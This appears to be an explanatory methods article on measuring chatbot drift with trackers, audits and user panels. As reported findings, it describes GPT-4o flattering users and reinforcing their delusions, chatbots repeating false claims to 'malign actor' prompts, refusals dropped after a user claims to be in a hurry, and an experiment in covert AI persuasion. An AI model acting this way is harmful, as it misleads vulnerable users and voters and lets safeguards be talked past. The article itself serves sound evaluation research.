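There is some evidence against a software fault. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers did not shift, though they varied so much from day to day that a small change would have been hard to see. Answers to questions about the election process did not shift either, so a fault would have had to affect only some of the prompts. Both companies could also have tightened their election safeguards nine weeks before the vote. Running an open model on the researchers' own computer would have helped to show whether the software was at fault. Nobody else could have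 changed that model, so a shift in its answers on 3 September would have meant that the fault was in the software.

The shift on 24 September was clearest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to event questions. On 23 September it predicted that 42% of voters would view Kamala Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably, which it called a net unfavourable rating. The next day it instead mentioned the challenges Harris faced in public perception. A day later, when asked about voting by income, it added a sentence on how richer and poorer voters tend to lean. No announced update explains these changes.

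The researchers created at least one false signal. To limit costs, they cut every answer off at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The models with web search often used those tokens to restate the question, which made their answers look alike. In mid-October, more of the answers from GPT-4o with web search were incomplete, which probably caused the jump on its chart.

### What else the election questions found

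The charts of change over time used only the plain form of each question. Cen and colleagues used the other 21 forms mainly to see how much a user's stated identity changed the answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most and GPT-4's generally least, while GPT-4o's varied strongly with party affiliation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers covered health savings accounts for a self-described Republican and expanding access to care for a self-described Democrat. A tracker that never states a user's identity would miss a change in how a model treats particular groups.

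The researchers also asked which candidate best fitted each of 27 descriptions. The models most often linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". For every description, more than 40% of the scoring went to "other" or "unsure". When so many answers are refusals, a change in willingness to answer can look like a change in opinion, so a tracker needs to report them separately.

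Many models also refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues instead asked them how all voters, and then each candidate's voters, would answer exit-poll questions. If a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 40% of all voters will call an issue important, its predictions imply an even split between the two candidates. GPT-4o's implied result depended on the question. Its answers about education and climate change pointed towards Harris, while its answers about how well the federal government was working pointed towards Trump.

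For one question, GPT-4o's predictions didn't fit any possible election result. It predicted that a smaller share of all voters would expect a better life for the next generation than among supporters of Harris, Trump or Joe Biden, and no mixture of the three groups could produce that. The indirect method therefore avoids refusals, but it doesn't reveal a settled forecast that a tracker could follow.

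### Fifty coding tasks a day

Cen and colleagues questioned models through the API and did not test chatbots, because chatbots have usage limits and earlier chats might influence later ones. MarginLab, a firm independent of the AI companies, tests a finished product, Claude Code. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and records how many the program completes. MarginLab runs the program as a customer would, so it can detect faults in the product layer, such as those of March and April 2026.

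In late January 2026 the tracker reported that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over the past month, a drop it labelled statistically significant. Programmers argued about this on Hacker News, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. For a single day's result, the tracker required a change of 14 points to call it significant. That is about 1.96 standard errors for 50 tasks, which is the right threshold only if the baseline is known exactly. If the baseline also came from one day's 50 tasks, the threshold should have been about 19 points.

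The claim about the month is harder to judge. The chart began on 8 January, so by 29 January it covered at most 22 days and 1,100 attempts. If the 58% baseline were exact, a fall of more than 2.9 points would be significant, so the 4-point fall would qualify. But if the baseline came from another sample of 1,100, the threshold would be 4.1 points and the fall would be slightly too small. A smaller baseline sample would raise the threshold further.

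MarginLab's comparison is more precise if the 50 tasks are the same every day. With the even spread of difficulty in Miller's example, the threshold for two samples of 1,100 would then drop to about 3.4 points, and the fall would be significant, though only for those 50 tasks. There was probably a small decline, but the tracker's label made it look more certain than it was.

A member of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that the company had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as it found it. The fault was in the harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. It was too short to explain a fall over the whole month, though some readers took it as confirmation of the tracker's result. To lower a 22-day average by 4 points, a fault on three of those days would have had to cut the pass rate by about 29 points. A drop that large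 is twice the daily threshold and would have been obvious on the chart. The tracker's publicity led Anthropic to explain the fault in public, but by its own account the company had already found and removed it.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark family the tasks come from, objected in the same discussion that 50 tasks run once a day were too few, and would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's developer agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and recommended the weekly figures, but said that larger samples were expensive. At API prices, 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day, so MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription. Running 300 tasks five times a day would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day at API prices. Even the existing 50 would cost about $36,000 to $55,000 a year, which is comparable to what Brandspeak quotes for continuous tracking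 of human consumers. Tests that use short questions instead of long programming tasks are cheap to run.

The co-author also suggested that overloaded servers might explain some of the variation. Others replied that a tracker should count this, because customers use the same servers. Server load is noise when checking whether the model changed, but it matters to someone deciding when to rely on the product. Because the tracker ran its test at the same hour every day, it could not show how quality varied with load, so it could not test several programmers' belief that Claude Code got worse when American users came online.

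*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives thresholds from a later stage of the project of 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. They shrink a little faster than sampling error, which falls with the square root of the number of tasks and would take 13.8 down to 5.2 and 2.6. The tracker also records running time, tool calls and tokens, which could show that the program needs more work to reach the same pass rate.

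The system being tested also changes, because MarginLab always uses the newest release of Claude Code and the best current model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This breaks Decision Analyst's rule that a tracker should keep its method constant, but it matches what customers receive. Each new model needs a new baseline, and comparing scores from before and after the switch measures the effect of replacing the model.

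The way a tracker displays its results can also mislead. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results as candlesticks, as in stock-market charts, each running from the previous day's pass rate to the current day's. In a stock-market chart, the share actually traded at both prices. Much of the difference between two days' pass rates can be sampling error, but the chart shows all of it as a rise or a fall.

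### The chat window and the programming interface

Most researchers test models through the API and assume the results also apply to the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption with 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They started from 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic experiences and speculative ideas. Each message was used four times, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 each tested on the ChatGPT website and through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusion. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand and used temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next.

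Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several. These are the average totals per reply:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
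| All harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, and through the API it almost never suggested that the user seek help. Its harmful scores on the two interfaces differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5 appeared slightly better through the API, but with only 14 conversations in each condition, that could be chance. The assistants' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviours, but the main results held whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

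These results suggest that the API overstates harm more for some models than for others. GPT-5's harmful score is less than a sixth of GPT-4o's through the API, but a little under a third of it on the website. Protective behaviour rose about seventeenfold through the API but only by a third on the website. A tracker that used only the API would have got the direction of the improvement right but greatly exaggerated its size.

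Survey researchers face a similar problem when they move a tracker from telephone to online interviews. People often describe themselves more favourably to a live interviewer than on a screen, so a change of method can look like a change of opinion. Researchers usually run both methods side by side for a time to estimate the difference. Both methods reach the same kind of person, but OpenAI's two interfaces may not deliver the same system. OpenAI's website can add its own system prompt and filters, and the company has said it may pass sensitive conversations to a different model. Any of these can change with an update, so researchers would have to keep repeating the comparison.

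Averages for whole conversations can hide differences too. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so mostly at the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end. GPT-5's pattern is safer for a user whose delusion is growing. A tracker that uses only single questions would miss this difference.

### A reversal in two months

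Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API conversations, from early October 2025, with similar ones from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, but by October it showed more protective than harmful behaviour.

The August conversations came from SpiralBench, a benchmark whose creator co-wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues kept only the 14 of its 30 opening messages that they had used themselves, and GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. GPT-4o's scores through the API hardly changed between the two dates. A change in the simulated user, the grader or the procedure should have moved those scores too, so GPT-4o served as a control.

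The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. In GPT-5's grades, the ratio of protective to harmful behaviour in October is of about the same order of magnitude as the ratio of harmful to protective behaviour in August. The human graders' scores for October give a protective-to-harmful ratio of only 2.6 to 1, and nobody graded the August conversations by hand.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a change in the same model, but they requested "gpt-5-chat-latest", which according to OpenAI's documentation points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI had probably replaced that version in the meantime. Researchers who tested GPT-5 in August and published in October would have described a system their readers could no longer use.

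### Can a dated version change?

Asking for a dated version prevents that kind of replacement, but the provider still controls the computers and software that run the model. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) lists several things a provider can change without renaming a version, including numerical precision, safety filters and how it groups requests for processing. Żatuchin cites Chen and colleagues as evidence, but they compared two versions with different dates, so their results cannot show that either one drifted.

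Anthropic's own record is better evidence that users can get worse answers even when nobody has retrained the model or meant to change it. The company investigated complaints about Claude in September 2025 and attributed them to infrastructure bugs, one of which sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word. Anthropic also said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. MarginLab built its tracker in response to this episode.

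Server load can also change answers without any bug. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers, which changes the totals very slightly. When two next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. This makes answers more varied but not necessarily worse. Server load may have caused the day-to-day variation that Cen and colleagues saw at a temperature of zero and could not explain.

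The shift in Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 September 2024 may be another case of a dated version changing, since the researchers had fixed the version and the model could not read the news. But the evidence is weak, because their software had problems on other dates. Huang cautiously treats the date of testing as part of the system under test, along with the version and the settings.

### Which brands do chatbots recommend?

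Companies now also measure how often chatbots recommend their brands by sending the same request many times and counting the brand names in the answers. This resembles the unaided awareness question in a brand tracker, with a chatbot as the respondent. Żatuchin calls the technique the Dice Roll Method, because each answer is one of many the chatbot could have given, and proposes a standard procedure for it based on five earlier studies by the same research group. Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the method.

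The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, such as 15 for good reliability. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they rested on artificial data that the analysis program had generated and substituted for the real answers. The revised version says researchers should run a small pilot first. They then compare two quantities: how much the average number of brands named differs between questions (c), and how much repeated answers to one question differ from each other (r). With n repeats, reliability is

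c / (c + r / n)

Setting this to the usual target of 0.80 and solving for n gives n = 4r / c. For 250 questions about different product categories, r was 0.080 and c was 0.414, so a single answer to each was enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, reliability was only 0.27 with five repeats. Reaching 0.80 would require about 54 repeats, but the estimate was so imprecise that Żatuchin gives no number.

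This kind of reliability measures how well the answers distinguish one question from another, which is easy when one question is about banks and another is about cars. A tracker has to distinguish this month's answers to a question from last month's, and that takes more repeats. Żatuchin simulated a large change, in which an answer from one side of the change would name more brands than an answer from the other about 74% of the time, leaving ties aside. Most of the earlier studies had used five answers. Comparing five answers from before the change with five from after detected it in only 15% to 19% of simulations, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 answers on each side.

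Counting brand names can also introduce errors. In one study, the program searched for names as strings of letters and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, because it was counting the "ey" in words such as "they" and "money". After Żatuchin corrected the program, it found EY in 437. Such an error inflates one company's score in a single study, and in a tracker it could also create a false trend. If an update made the chatbot's answers longer, the chatbot would appear to mention EY more often.

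As part of the procedure, researchers check for drift by comparing the first half of their answers with the second. Żatuchin applied this check to the 150 answers about Valentine's gifts, all of which the group collected on 15 February 2026. A comparison within one day can reveal a fault that began that afternoon, but not whether a chatbot's recommendations changed over weeks or months.

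## Periodic audits whose questions change each time

When a tracker asks the same questions every day, its results can be compared from one day to the next, but the questions become outdated after months or years. Chatbots may have learned the answers since the last wave, and users may have moved on to other subjects. New questions keep the tracker relevant, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones, and harder questions lower the score even if no chatbot has changed.

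In November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024, KFF, an American health research organisation, asked ChatGPT and the Google and Microsoft chatbots whether the same 11 false health claims were true. Because the questions stayed the same, any difference between rounds had to come from the chatbots, the information available to them or chance. But the claims were already circulating in 2023, so better answers in 2024 would be weak evidence of how the chatbots handle a new rumour.

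The correct answer to a question can change even when the wording stays the same. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. After such a change, the fact checkers have to update the answer they count as correct, and a chatbot that repeats its previously correct answer is now wrong.

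### How survey trackers change a questionnaire

Survey trackers also need new questions from time to time, for example when a competitor enters the market or a wording becomes dated. Researchers usually keep a core of old questions and change the rest. For at least one wave, they also give the old version to a random half of respondents and the new version to the other half.

Suppose that in December 38% of respondents know a brand under the old wording. In March the sample is split at random, and 40% know the brand under the old wording and 46% under the new one. The two halves should otherwise differ only by chance, so the 6-point gap estimates the effect of the wording. In June the researchers use only the new wording and get 49%. Subtracting the gap gives 43% on the old scale, a rise of 5 points since December. Comparing the June and December figures directly would have shown a rise of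 11 points.

Bridging adds sampling error. With 400 interviews behind each of the four readings, the linked comparison of December with June has a margin of error of 9.6 points, against 6.8 for a direct comparison of two waves. Any error in the estimated gap also affects every later comparison that spans the change in questions, so the bridging wave should have a larger sample than usual. If answers to the core questions stay level while answers to the revised questions jump, the revision is the likely cause.

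### Ten new false claims in every wave

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits chatbots with fresh questions. According to the *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. They ask about the claim neutrally as an "innocent user", use a leading prompt to request details as if the claim were true, and pose as a "malign actor" trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation. With ten chatbots, this gives 300 answers.

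NewsGuard's analysts count an answer as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as misinformation if it repeats the claim (even with a caveat), and as a non-response if it does neither. The failure rate is the share of answers that are misinformation or non-responses. NewsGuard sells tests to AI companies and licenses its catalogue of false claims to them, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures.

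A survey tracker usually keeps its questions and draws new respondents. NewsGuard keeps roughly the same respondents, the chatbots, and draws new questions. It ran a wave every month from July 2024 and had moved to quarterly waves by 2026. The table gives most of the waves up to August 2025, in percentages of all answers:

| Wave | False | Non-response | Debunked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 59.3 |
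| August 2024 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| September 2024 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| October 2024 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| November 2024 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| December 2024 | 40.3 | 21.7 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| March 2025 | 30.9 | 10.6 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| April 2025 | 28.2 | 13.3 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| June 2025 | 28.5 | 11.5 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| July 2025 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| August 2025 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 |

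Two waves do not belong in this series because NewsGuard's January 2025 report covered seven languages and its May 2025 report used only claims from Pravda, a Russian network of websites designed to influence chatbots. NewsGuard's March 2025 report also included an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek from China. If an added chatbot gives false answers 30 percentage points more often than the other ten, it raises the average by almost 3 points.

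The most recent published rate of false answers is more than 28%, from NewsGuard's January 2026 report. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but the public page gives no rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the report. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a separate experiment with NewsGuard, in which NPR judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The experiment used its own questions, so its results cannot extend the series.

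NewsGuard sometimes explains its results by the difficulty of the questions. Its September 2024 report attributes that month's improvement to several claims that were unusually prominent and that many websites had already debunked. The failure rate rose again in the October report. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, blame the high share of false answers in June 2025 on breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. But that share was almost the same as in April, so there was no rise to explain.

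### Was December 2024 really worse?

The share of false answers rose from 26.7% (80 answers) in NewsGuard's November 2024 report to 40.3% (121 answers) in its December 2024 report. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points and the margin of error 7.5, so a rise of 13.7 points would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the 300 answers in each wave concern only ten claims, and a convincing claim can fool many chatbots at once. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Talbot and Olson report that six repeated the claim as fact, although only 28% of all answers that month were false. They picked this claim because it was the most widely repeated, so it doesn't show how much claims usually differ in how many chatbots they fool.

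When answers come in groups, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers about each claim, here 30, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same claim. The true value of ρ is unknown. If it is 0.2, an assumption for this example, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, from 7.5 to 19.5 points, and the jump falls well inside it. Other assumptions give these results:

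| Assumed correlation | Independent answers that would be equally precise | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 7.5 points |
| 0.05 | 122 | 11.7 points |
| 0.1 | 77 | 14.8 points |
| 0.2 | 44 | 19.5 points |
| 0.3 | 31 | 23.3 points |

The jump stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.08. At that level, the share of false answers would typically vary from claim to claim by about 13 points either side of the average, which doesn't seem like much for such different claims.

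The series gives a rough idea of the real figure. Over the first six waves, the false share had a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If the chatbots had not changed and their answers had been independent, it would have been about 2.5 points. A correlation of 0.34 could account for all of the extra variation, but some of it probably came from real changes in the chatbots, and six waves are too few for a good estimate. NewsGuard's figures cannot show whether the chatbots became worse in December or the claims it chose happened to be harder.

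The same uncertainty applies when the failure rate appears unchanged. NewsGuard's April 2025 report cited a failure rate identical to March's as a sign of no overall progress. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error for that comparison is about 20 points, so the audits could have missed a substantial improvement or decline.

NewsGuard could get much more precision from the same number of answers by spreading them over more claims. With 100 claims and three answers to each, a correlation of 0.2 would widen the margin only from 7.5 to 8.8 points. But the analysts would have to research ten times as many claims and could test each chatbot on only some of them.

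Auditors could also link one wave to the next by repeating some old claims, but the results may not be comparable if the claims are about the news. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that later replications can give different results, partly because chatbots start citing new debunks. The effect is uneven, since Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about claims both before and after Full Fact had written about them. An improvement on old claims could therefore come from better chatbots or from better material online.

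Until a provider withdraws an earlier version of a model, auditors could ask the old and new versions about the same claims on the same day, with the same web search. Both would have access to the same articles, so any difference in their answers would come from the versions themselves or from chance. This is the closest equivalent to running two questionnaires side by side.

### When chatbots stop refusing

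NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2025 with those from August 2024. False answers rose from 18% to 35%, while debunks rose from 51% to 65%. The failure rate, which counts both false answers and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35% because non-responses dropped from 31% to zero once chatbots had web search. On balance, 17 of those 31 points became false answers and 14 became debunks.

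Which year was better depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal. If a refusal does one unit of harm, a false answer w units and a debunk none, the harm per 100 prompts was 18w + 31 in 2024 and 35w in 2025. The two are equal when w is 31/17, or about 1.8, so the chatbots got worse if a false answer is at least twice as harmful as a refusal. NewsGuard (2025) reports both measures in its announcement but puts the near-doubling of false answers in the headline.

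When a prompt is written as a malign actor's request for propaganda, a chatbot that declines has arguably done the right thing, but under NewsGuard's definitions a bare refusal appears to count as a failure. Separate results for the three prompt styles would show how often ordinary questions get false answers.

The choice of month matters just as much. NewsGuard (2024) found 30% false answers in July 2024, and NewsGuard's July 2025 report found 20%, so a year-on-year comparison one month earlier would have shown an improvement on both measures. With a correlation of 0.2, the rise between the two Augusts is just within its 18-point margin of error. The fall in non-responses is better established because it continued through several waves.

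Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that the share of false answers from Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 17% over the year. With 30 answers in each wave, that is an increase from two false answers to five.

### Seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Auditors can also take their questions from the public. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries, before the US midterm elections. The organisation, a nonprofit that Gardner founded, hired the consultancy Dewey Digital to do the research. The team used popular Google autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to ask about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close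 races. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers.

Keeping the public's wording is sensible because Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that six chatbots answered news questions much less reliably when prompts were imperfect. But autocomplete shows what people type into search engines, and they may write differently to chatbots.

In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The precision of these figures depends on the October sample, which was only part of the 151,872 answers. Answers about one state's rules may also share a mistake, just as NewsGuard's answers cluster by claim.

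ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another audit before the midterms, found that 12% of answers to its general English questions were inaccurate or outdated, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. ISD's total for problem answers was higher, at 29%, because it included answers that were only incomplete or unclear. ISD regarded all of the 12% as potentially misleading, while the nonprofit put only 5.9% of answers in that category.

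McQue (2026) covered the nonprofit's study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had used an API for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

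The objection is plausible because Kirgis and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT's website and API. Companies also raised it against an earlier election test. In Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, an Anthropic representative says that election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot before the API. The nonprofit's comparison addresses the objection directly, but outsiders would need the number of answers and the error rate on each interface to judge it.

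The nonprofit also changed its questions during the study. In September it added Spanish versions of four questions, and it planned to add sets on election integrity in the final week and on results and legal disputes after the vote. The overall error rate could therefore change just because the mix of questions did. The nonprofit planned a final report for early November, covering more than 300,000 answers. To show a trend, the report would need to compare answers to questions the team had asked throughout.

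The chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These figures combine refusals with technical errors and missing answers, so readers cannot tell a deliberate policy from a broken connection. If researchers include these cases in the total when they calculate an error rate, a chatbot can also appear more accurate by answering fewer questions.

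Some refusals last only a few messages. Bot Mutiny reports that in NPR's own test, five chatbots all declined at first to recommend candidates in New York races to a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. NPR then told them the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. The nonprofit's researchers call these "leaky refusals". A tracker that scored only first replies would have recorded 15 refusals in 15 conversations, although eight ended with a list.

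## Following the same people over time

NewsGuard tests the same chatbots in every wave but changes the questions. With a panel of users, researchers ask the same people the same questions each time, so they can see which individuals changed. A panel also measures the average change more precisely than fresh samples of the same size.

### Why a panel measures change more precisely

Suppose researchers ask 500 chatbot users in January, and again in July, whether they act on its advice without checking it. About 40% say yes each time. With two fresh samples, the variance of the change is 2p(1 − p)/n. In a panel, people's second answers tend to resemble their first, so much of the sampling error cancels. If r is the correlation between the two sets of answers,

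variance of the change = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / n

If the same people's answers in two waves have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the change is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 / 500), or 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 for fresh samples. The minimum detectable change falls from 8.7 points to 4.8. Fresh samples would need about 1,670 interviews in each wave to match that.

In this example, about 36 of the 500 people switch from yes to no and another 36 from no to yes. The other 428 give the same answer twice, so they don't affect the measured change. With fresh samples, chance differences between the two groups of 500 add error even if nobody changes their mind.

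The gain is small when people's answers fluctuate. For a question about today's mood, the correlation might be only 0.2, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. A panel also measures the average level across both waves less precisely than fresh samples do, because the second interview partly repeats the first. In the original example, the standard error of that average is 2.0 points for the panel and 1.5 for fresh samples.

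### When the overall rate hides what happens to users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in January, and 200 of them (20%) show signs of dependence. By July, 260 of those 1,000 people do. Another 1,000 light users have joined by then, and 60 of them show such signs, so the overall rate is 320 out of 2,000, or 16%. A repeated cross-section would show a fall of 4 points, and the provider might credit a recent update, even though the rate among the original users has risen by 6 points.

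Researchers could also find this rise by following a cohort, a group defined by a shared starting point. Each wave would draw a fresh sample of people who were using the chatbot in January. The cohort has to include those who have since stopped using it. If 200 of 1,000 users show signs of dependence, and 200 of the others leave while nobody else changes, the rate among current users rises from 20% to 25% although no one has become more dependent.

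A panel recruited in January has the opposite gap, because it excludes everyone who joined later. Researchers can fill this gap by replacing part of the panel at each wave. If they replace a quarter of the 500 members in the first example, the standard error of the change is about 2.1 points, well below the 3.1 points for fresh samples.

### The Communicus design

Communicus, an advertising research firm in Tucson, Arizona, interviews the same people before and after a campaign. It sorts them by whether they noticed the advertising and compares how much each group changed. It finds out who noticed by giving respondents limited cues from the advertisements, with different kinds of cues for television commercials and magazine pages. Clients use the results to estimate their return on the campaign.

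Suppose that 30% of the people who later notice a commercial already intend to buy the product, compared with 20% of the others. After the campaign the figures are 38% and 22%, so a single survey then would show a 16-point gap. Communicus would compare the 8-point rise among those who noticed the commercial with the 2-point rise among the others, and credit the advertising with the 6-point difference. This avoids crediting the advertising for a gap that existed beforehand because the brand's fans were more likely to notice its commercials.

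However, the design removes only differences that stay constant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 panel members start looking for a car during a campaign, which raises their intention to buy the advertised model by 50 points whether or not they see a commercial. People looking for a car are more likely to notice car commercials, so 80 of these 100 notice the campaign, compared with 360 of the other 900. Average intention rises by 9.1 points among those who noticed it and 1.8 points among those who did not. The campaign's estimated effect would be the difference, 7.3 points, even if it had no effect.

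A second wave before the campaign would show whether the two groups were already changing at different rates, but it could not identify people who started shopping later. Only a holdout group reliably accounts for them. Faulty memory can bias the result in the other direction, because people who saw the commercial and forgot it end up in the comparison group, which makes the advertising look less effective.

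Comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot has the same weakness. Someone whose relationship ends may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

### Experiments that follow people for weeks

Random assignment can avoid this problem, but only for the factors that researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The team randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open). Every week, participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

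Fang, Liu and colleagues first reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. But the voices made people talk for longer, about 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for text. Random assignment therefore no longer ensured that voice and text users who spent the same time with the chatbot were otherwise similar. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects of either the voices or the conversation topics.

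The first version also linked heavier daily use to more loneliness and dependence and less contact with people, after adjusting for each participant's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is open to the same objection as the Communicus comparison. Loneliness fell slightly across all nine groups, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out a seasonal cause.

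*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for 21 days as they either used a companion chatbot or, in the control group, played word games. A much larger experiment by the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. With two equal groups, a study of that size could detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that chatbot conversations could leave people lonelier even if they enjoyed them.

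Following people also shows whether a first impression lasts. In trials with 3,534 participants, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted models' internal activity to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. People liked the relationship-seeking models at once, but over four weeks this appeal declined while signs of attachment grew, which a one-day test would have missed. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most liking and attachment, so comparing only the two extremes could have missed the strongest effect.

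Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups to study persuasion in ordinary use. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used the unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

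If the three groups were equal and nobody dropped out, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. That rules out a covert effect near 0.36, but the estimate of 0.034 is consistent with no effect. Adjusting for each person's earlier view would narrow the margin. The effect may be small because people rarely raised the subject, so it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak. The result is useful to a monitor because it reflects how often the subject comes up.

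A large immediate effect may also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate study of donations, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

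### Following users for a year

Loneliness and dependence may take longer than a month to develop. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Four waves of data let Folk and Dunn test whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use.

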